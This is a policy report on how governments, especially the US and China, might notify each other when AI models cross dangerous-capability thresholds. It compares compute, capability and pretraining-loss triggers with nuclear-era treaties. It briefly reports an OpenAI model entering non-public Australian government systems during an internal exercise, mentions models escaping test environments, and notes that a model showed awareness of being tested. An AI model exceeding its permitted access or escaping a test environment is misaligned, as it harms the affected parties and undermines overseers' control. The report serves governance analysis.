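# Notifying Foreign Governments When an AI Model Crosses a Dangerous-Capability Threshold

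## What would governments tell each other, and what have they agreed so far?

Capability notification is a proposed arrangement between states that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A government would tell other governments if it learned that a model on its territory could do something dangerous, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon or run a major cyberattack. States have had similar arrangements for missile tests and reactor accidents since the 1980s. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but no public agreement requires either country to report what a model can do.

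Suppose an American company trains a model and asks biologists to test it before release. They find that the model helps people with a modest scientific education complete steps in making a pathogen that such people used to fail. Nothing has leaked and nobody has come to harm. The company tells US officials, who must decide whether to tell the Chinese government. A warning would give China time to prepare and to check whether its own laboratories are close to the same capability. It would also show a rival how far the American company has got and where to look for something worth stealing.

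This report concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model's developer is the company that trains it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that calls for some action once a model reaches it, such as tighter security or a delayed release. A crossing occurs when a model reaches the threshold, whether or not anyone notices. A capability trigger is a rule that requires one government to notify another when somebody finds, suspects or expects a crossing. The main alternative is a compute trigger, which requires notification when the computation used in training passes a set number of operations.

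A notification is a message from one government to another that a listed event has happened or is about to happen. Notifying a government that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold would not give it a veto over the model's release. Washington could tell Beijing about a model in the evening and let the company release it the next morning. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste goes further by requiring an exporting state to inform the importing state of a shipment and wait for written consent before the waste can move.

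An incident alert is a message that something has gone wrong with an AI system. OpenAI has disclosed an event that might call for one. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached the records of individual patients or clients. A prompt alert could have told Australia what had happened and that nobody had ordered an attack. The company in the pathogen case has no such incident to report. Some events involve both an incident and a newly revealed ability, as when a model breaks out of a test environment. But an agreement limited to incidents covers an ability only after it has caused trouble.

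Diplomats would class both kinds of message as confidence-building measures, which are often voluntary steps that rival states take to lower the risk of misreading each other. An early example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. An officer who saw columns moving towards the border could then check whether they matched an announced exercise, although the agreement did not reduce the forces in Europe.

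### Planned acts and discovered facts

A state that has to report its troop manoeuvres also decides when they happen, and the same is true of missile launches. In an agreement signed in Moscow on May 31, 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to notify each other at least 24 hours before any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The message gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. It travels between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, dedicated offices that the two governments had agreed in 1987 to open in their capitals. A government can always meet the deadline because it knows about its own launch before anyone else does and can hold the missile until it has sent the message. Breaking the rule is also hard to hide, because early-warning satellites detect launches and an unannounced missile stands out within minutes.

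On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and Moscow did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms with fallout they had picked up outdoors, and that evening the Soviet government made its first public announcement. By the end of September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The notifying state must "forthwith" tell the countries that the release may reach, either directly or through the IAEA, what has happened, when and where, and must then pass on further information as it comes in.

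The convention doesn't set a deadline in hours. A deadline would need a starting point, and for an accident the only workable one is the moment when somebody responsible knows of it. A state can announce a planned act beforehand but can report a fact only after discovering it, and the choice between AI triggers depends on that difference.

Developers plan training runs in advance. They book the chips and know roughly how much computation a run will use, so they could give notice weeks ahead, which is much of the appeal of a compute trigger. They do not choose a dangerous capability the way they choose the size of a training run, and may learn of it only when a test or a user reveals it. Releases are also planned, so governments could promise each other notice before the release of any model over a capability threshold. That would help with timing, but someone would still have to find out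 that the model is over the threshold, and the promise would not cover models that developers keep for their own use.

Under the 1986 nuclear accident convention, a likely radioactive release is enough to trigger the duty to notify. A capability agreement could likewise cover threshold crossings that a developer suspects or expects. The convention also lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and AI negotiators would probably be tempted to include a similar exemption for military models. That would exclude some of the systems that a rival most wants to hear about.

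Soviet silence about Chernobyl lasted only two days because fallout reached Swedish detectors. An AI model that can help design a pathogen gives off nothing that another country can detect at its border. A government that hears nothing from its rival therefore cannot tell whether no model has crossed the threshold, one has crossed it unnoticed, or someone has found a crossing and kept quiet. Silence is informative under the 1988 agreement on missile launches, because it means either that no launch is coming or that the other side is openly cheating. With a capability trigger, a government would learn rather little from silence unless the agreement also gave each side some way to check.

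### The American and Chinese record in 2026

The US and Chinese governments had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. When President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, he and President Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation and agreed to launch talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese and American specialists assessed the result somewhat differently. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum at Stanford, described the new channels for consultation as promising but uncertain.

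On Sunday, September 20, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quoted him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the first and second AI powers. China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials had kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

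It accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, and each government published its own text. In the seventh item of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the sides agree to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026. They "also agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Both governments' texts are lists of summit outcomes, without the definitions, deadlines or named offices that the treaties of the 1980s contain.

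The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, prints its wording beside the Chinese text, and the two passages nearly match. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text has "in" November. The White House also replaced "AI" throughout with "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for the technology as a whole, as Berkowitz (2026) explained in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might go unused for some time, though neither government seems to intend this. The two governments still need to agree on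 which systems their alerts would cover, and so far they use different terms for those systems.

The last item on Beijing's list is separate and covers the armed forces, which agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it.

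In its public statements over the following weeks, China sought something broader than a warning line. On October 23, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not mention the incident channel in the remarks Xinhua reported.

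Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel's purpose on November 10, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and to exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command. The channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to the summary of the Treasury's text in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent said the meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

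Trump and Xi met there on November 19, three days after Washington had announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and asked that AI always remain under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not gone into what the minimum would be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quoted him as opposing strong regulation of AI.

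Bessent described a firmer result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions only Xi's general appeal for human control, so for now the American side is the only source for the military commitment. The commitment is a promise about conduct and gives neither government anything to report.

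It is doubtful that the dialogue itself took place in November. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes. Neither Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting nor the press accounts of Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a session, a delegation or a decision about the channel. The two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. If officials did hold a separate session, they have published nothing from it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

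### What the texts leave open

The published statements cover serious incidents and, on the American side, exchanges about testing, but they do not define a serious incident. Berkowitz pointed this out the day after the fact sheet appeared. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported that it was still unclear what counts as a serious incident, who would staff the channel, and what either side should do after an alert.

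Bessent's phrase about a nation's own models seems to partly answer the first question. It follows the logic of the 1986 convention, which puts the duty to notify on the state where the accident happened. That approach fits the Medicare case well enough, since OpenAI knew what its model had done, but it fits misuse badly. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks. If a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese model on rented machines, the victim will probably know of the attack before Beijing does, so the government responsible for the alert will have nothing to report. The published wording also leaves it unclear whether states would be required to send alerts or only given a channel for doing so.

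The history of missile warnings suggests that governments should decide early who will send notifications and who will receive them. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia weeks before, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached President Yeltsin before they worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The 1986 convention requires each state to name a contact point that is available around the clock, and the 1988 agreement names the offices that send and receive notifications, but the American and Chinese texts do neither.

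According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argued that the United States and China have no common understanding of how to respond to an alert, and that one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 1986 convention requires the reporting state to answer requests for further information as far as is reasonably practicable. Neither government's statement contains anything comparable, so a government that received an alert would not know whether it could ask questions or expect answers.

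Nothing in the texts requires Washington to share the biologists' finding about the pathogen through the new channel, though nothing forbids it. The planned exchange on testing comes closest to preparing for such reports, since two governments that have never compared how they test models could hardly agree on when a test result is serious enough to report. But Bessent is the only source for that item, and China's public summary does not list it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow whom EconoTimes also cited, thought cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust between the two governments could hold it back.

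## Why not use the amount of training computation as the trigger?

Washington and Beijing could avoid comparing their tests by agreeing to report every training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. Nobody would have to test a model by asking it for help with a pathogen. The European Union and California have already written compute thresholds into law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for international AI agreements, found that most of them also start from a compute threshold.

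### Counting the operations

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For the kind of model that the leading developers train, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that are used for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to run the model and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

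Calculating the total from the hardware gives nearly the same figure. Suppose a developer uses 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them working at 40 per cent of that rate. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^23 a day, and finish the run in 28 days, for a total of about 2.4 × 10^25. Anyone who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can calculate an upper limit on the total without seeing the model.

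A treaty would have to specify how to count computation. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so 10^26 low-precision operations take less hardware and time than 10^26 precise ones. Scholefield and colleagues also note disagreement about whether to count only pretraining, the long opening stage in which a model learns to predict text, or also later training and even the computation used to run the model.

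### Compute lines in law

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls this order the "first living example" of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that used the same figure, but the governor vetoed it.

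The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer may include arguments that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may add models below the threshold on other grounds, including their capabilities. Evidence about the model itself can therefore overturn the presumption.

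An American company that sells a model in Europe must already notify a foreign authority, the European Commission, of a large training run. The notice comes from the company rather than from a government, though, and the duty does not cover models that the company keeps for its own use outside Europe.

California's current law, SB 53, from September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers). A developer that crosses the threshold becomes subject to the law and must, among other duties, report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Crossing the threshold does not in itself oblige the developer to tell anyone.

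Training computation has advantages as a treaty trigger. Developers plan their training runs, so a government could promise a month's notice of every large run and keep the promise, and the other government would learn of a model before it existed. Neither government would have to show how its experts test models for knowledge of weapons, or argue about whether a test was hard enough.

A rival government can also check part of what it is told about training computation. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier work that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. A government that has worked out from chip sales and power supply that a site holds 25,000 chips knows the maximum amount of computation the site could have used for training in a month. It still doesn't know whether the site trained one large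 model, trained several small ones, or ran existing models for customers.

### Capable models below the line

These advantages matter little if dangerous models come from training runs too small to report. The link between computation and danger rests on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have observed in trained models. More computation makes a model better at predicting text, and better predictors tend to be more capable in general. But these patterns describe the effect of using more computation with a given training method, and developers keep improving their methods.

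On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, reported this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and said that public estimates of the company's training computation had typically been too high. According to a Chinese account of his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. If the United States had promised to notify China of every run above that threshold, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would not have triggered a notice.

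Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the ones that matter. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and calls the news bad for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26. He supposed, for illustration, that the first version of Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26. If the training methods found in 2026 are three times as efficient, repeating it would still take 10^26. On those guesses, the repeat would only just reach the threshold.

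It would not do so for long. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a given level of capability needs a sixth as much training computation after twelve months. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today then needs

10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, and

10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

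Within two years, the computation needed to reach the same capability falls below the EU's threshold as well as California's. It falls tenfold about every fifteen months, so lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations delays the problem by only a little over a year. Efficiency gains also make training harder to detect. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example would need almost four months to perform 10^26 operations. After two years of efficiency gains, 1,250 of those chips could reach the same capability in about nine weeks, and a site that size would be much harder for a rival to spot.

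The sixfold rate may not hold for much smaller training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A method that cut the cost of a frontier model may therefore do less for someone trying to reproduce it on a small budget. The sixfold figure is also an average from before the rapid progress of 2026, and it describes general ability, so the cost of training a model that can help with pathogens could fall faster or more slowly.

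Training efficiency also varies between developers, which matters more in a treaty than in a domestic law. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a Claude model below the threshold may be more capable than a competitor's model above it. Under a treaty based on computation, the country with better algorithms would report less often, even though its models would give the other country more reason to worry.

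### What a training count leaves out

A rule that counts only pretraining computation misses gains in ability from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were at almost the same level after pretraining, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference in their final ability to reinforcement learning. SB 53 avoids this gap by counting every stage of training, though Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the total can still be below 10^26.

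Computation spent when a model runs is harder to include in the trigger. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. Under a treaty based on training runs, the computation figure would already have been recorded by then, and someone other than the developer may be running the model.

Distillation probably opens the worst gap in a computation trigger for an agreement between states. A developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, and the smaller model picks up some abilities without the training that first produced them. Suppose one company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, and another uses 5 × 10^24 to train a small one on its answers. The small model falls far below California's threshold and also below the EU's. The preamble to the AI Act would also count the computation used to generate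 synthetic training data, which solves part of the problem when the regulator can see both models. But if the large model is American and the small one Chinese, Beijing would have no training run to report, even if the small model had acquired the ability that worried Washington.

### Pretraining loss as a middle way

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure of what pretraining has achieved, whatever it cost. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, or equivalently by pretraining loss. To find the loss, a developer gives a freshly pretrained model some text that it has never seen and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. With n tokens, the loss is

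L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(next token, given the text before it)

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. OpenAI reported a log-perplexity, which is the same thing as loss, of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra on text from its own codebase. Taken as a natural logarithm, that means the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens.

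Loss reflects improvements in the training method as well as extra computation, so it captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, without running any dangerous experiment. Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He expected new transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. Governments could use the same figures to decide when to notify each other, without having to decide whether development should halt.

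Diplomats would need to agree on a definition quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's best internal model in November stood at 0.732. If the faster rate continued, its successors would enter Pachocki's range about two and a half months later and leave it after four, and diplomats seldom finish a definition in that time. The projection is crude because it extends a short trend measured on a small body of text.

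Kaplan welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but he objected to using loss as a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of pretraining loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reproduces the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
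| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss threshold set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have flagged GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from GPT-4.5, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later training improved OpenAI's models enormously over those almost three years. A government relying on loss would have learned almost nothing about these improvements.

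Kaplan also worried that developers could easily raise a model's measured loss, which customers never see, without harming the final product. A company could do this by changing how it winds down pretraining or by training partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the absurd example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. They expect competent auditors to notice such a blatant case but admit that subtler ones may be hard to judge, since a company might have honest reasons for changing its training goal.

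His remaining objection is that a cap would stop developers from improving pretraining, so they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which in Anthropic's experience can magnify flaws in how a model behaves. He offered some early evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. He conceded that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which weakens the comparison. The objection has much less force against notification, because a developer that crosses the threshold is allowed to continue. It would only matter if a company changed its training to stay above the threshold loss and avoid a report.

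The larger difficulty for two rival governments is that nobody can yet compare loss across laboratories. Each laboratory measures loss on its own text and splits that text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models predict the same passage with a total loss of 90. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first reports a loss of 0.90 and the second 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. But the two governments would then have to trust that third party with their best unreleased models, because only someone with access to a model can measure its loss.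 Training computation, by contrast, leaves traces in chips and electricity.

Larsen and colleagues still favour loss limits as one part of a larger regime, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside tests of the finished model. Both positions seem reasonable for notification. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to test a model sooner, but a foreign health ministry can't tell from it whether to prepare for anything.

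### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Scholefield and colleagues describe a version in which the compute count is an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination, not proof that they are dangerous. Many false alarms are acceptable in a filter, because each one leads only to a further look. Defenders also expect the threshold to change. One treaty proposal in the review has the parties meet at least once a year to revise it, and other researchers suggest revisions as often as every couple of months.

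Experts were already divided along these lines before the disclosures of 2026. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports specialists' responses to 98 statements about thresholds. Of the 379 specialists invited in the autumn of 2024, 166 took part. Some valued training computation because it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others objected that developers could game such thresholds and that they might soon stop working. Respondents widely agreed that computation alone should not decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. Most also wanted companies to disclose any breach of a threshold publicly and inform key stakeholders, but the survey did not ask whether governments should tell rivals. Its sample was skewed towards the expert network of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and its questions assumed that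 some kind of threshold was worth having.

The filter argument answers the complaint that many large models are harmless. It is weaker against the evidence from Anthropic, which concerns capable models that fall below the threshold and so get no closer look. This has already happened under domestic rules. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which McCandlish expected to affect his own company more than most others.

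A lower threshold covers more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor, complained in October that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. He is right about the trend. As chips become cheaper, ordinary firms will cross any fixed threshold, while better algorithms let dangerous models stay below it. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would catch more of those models, but it would also send each government a growing number of notices about harmless ones. International proposals have gone as low as 10^21, which would produce an enormous number of such notices.

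Exempting small companies, as Anthropic's focus on large developers would, keeps the number of notifications manageable. This works as long as the dangerous models come from companies with a lot of hardware. That is plausible for now, since Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual training runs need less of it. A treaty could therefore require notice of training runs above 10^25 operations by developers that control very large numbers of chips, and revise both figures every year. A rival government would then know which models to ask about, but it would get a useful answer only if both sides agreed on what a model must be able to do to count as dangerous.

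## What counts as crossing a capability threshold?

No two governments share a definition of a dangerous model, but developers have published their own since 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies for severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the independent AI evaluator METR, found twelve such policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to define thresholds, and the EU's code of practice calls for "measurable" risk tiers, but both let the companies choose the wording.

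### Thresholds for biological weapons

All nine companies cover biological weapons, so their wording is easiest to compare there. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, repeats the biological thresholds that the company calls High and Critical elsewhere. Google DeepMind's wording is from the 2025 version that METR quoted. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, jointly published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*.

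| Framework | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team can design and deploy a novel weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
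| OpenAI | Gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with laboratory equipment, makes a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | No second level |
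| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | "Yellow line": early-warning signs, which call for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | "Red line": an intolerable level, which calls for suspending development or deployment |

A model that can coach science graduates through growing a known pathogen, but can't help them spread it, would cross OpenAI's lower threshold, which covers creating a threat. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the same model doesn't cross its own lower threshold, which covers people who make or obtain a weapon and also deploy it. A model that runs an automated laboratory and produces a known, regulated pathogen by itself would cross OpenAI's upper threshold but not Anthropic's, which applies only to novel weapons.

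The companies also disagree about how much harm is enough. OpenAI's framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to adopt any law's definition. An attack that killed 300 people would exceed OpenAI's minimum but fall far short of the harms Anthropic describes.

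Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which is roughly the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Whether a model crosses it therefore depends on how many people could and would use the model's help, as well as on how much help it gives, and even a little help could be enough if very many people were able to use it. A foreign government could not check Google DeepMind's conclusion without knowing how many attackers the company had assumed.

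The choice of baseline matters more for notification than for a company's own precautions. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for its upper threshold assumes access only to the best models of 2023. Once freely available models exceed a fixed baseline, every new frontier model will probably exceed it too, and a rival will learn very little from the twentieth notice. Governments could instead compare each model with the best one anybody can download. Notices would then stay rare, but the danger could grow in steps too small to report.

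OpenAI's High level and the Chinese yellow line both call for stronger safeguards, but they mark different levels of risk. The yellow line is an early warning, set before a model becomes dangerous, whereas a model at OpenAI's High level already adds significantly to the risk of severe harm. If both governments notified at those points, China would tend to report a given model earlier than the United States would.

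The companies don't have matching thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI has a detailed set of tiers for cyberattacks, but none of the four thresholds on Anthropic's current list is specifically about them. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research.

Companies also rewrite their thresholds. Until 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs". In May, the company adopted the current wording about a team and a missing specialist. The July policy is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its main safety policy. If a treaty relied on company policies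 to define its thresholds, an American company could change what the US government had to tell China by editing its own policy.

### From wording to verdict

Developers can't test these definitions directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. According to OpenAI's framework, its staff instead start from a threat scenario, such as a graduate trying to grow a known pathogen in a small laboratory. They then choose safer proxy tasks, such as working out why a harmless culture died, to stand in for the hard steps of the scenario. Before testing, they set a score that would suggest the model has crossed the threshold. After the tests, they add other evidence, including attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and reach what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment".

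A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. OpenAI holds that some tests can help show that a model has not crossed a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. A model that cannot explain why a culture died is unlikely to help a novice fix a failed experiment, but one that answers every written question may still fail when a real novice leaves out a crucial detail.

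Anthropic no longer commits to particular tests. In October 2024 it replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to show that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold, because its most accurate tests were changing too often. The company acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. Judgement plays a growing part as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

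An outsider would struggle to predict from a company's published policy whether it will judge that a model has crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

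The reviewers acknowledge that those scores rest partly on their own judgement, and the scores predate the 2026 rewrites. Some of the vagueness still seems avoidable, since a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The rest may be harder to remove. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in modelling these risks, although the EU's code requires companies to use state-of-the-art modelling. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails and estimate the odds of each, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

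A vague threshold definition causes more harm in an agreement between rival governments than in a company's internal policy. A cautious company can treat an unclear case as a crossing and add safeguards, but a government that doesn't want to notify its rival can use the same wording to conclude, without lying, that no crossing has occurred.

### How sure must a government be?

Two governments that use the same wording and the same tests could still disagree about when to send a notice. One might wait until tests showed that a model had crossed the threshold, while the other might act as soon as its experts could no longer rule out a crossing or expected one soon. OpenAI went through two of these stages with a model called Astra in the summer of 2026.

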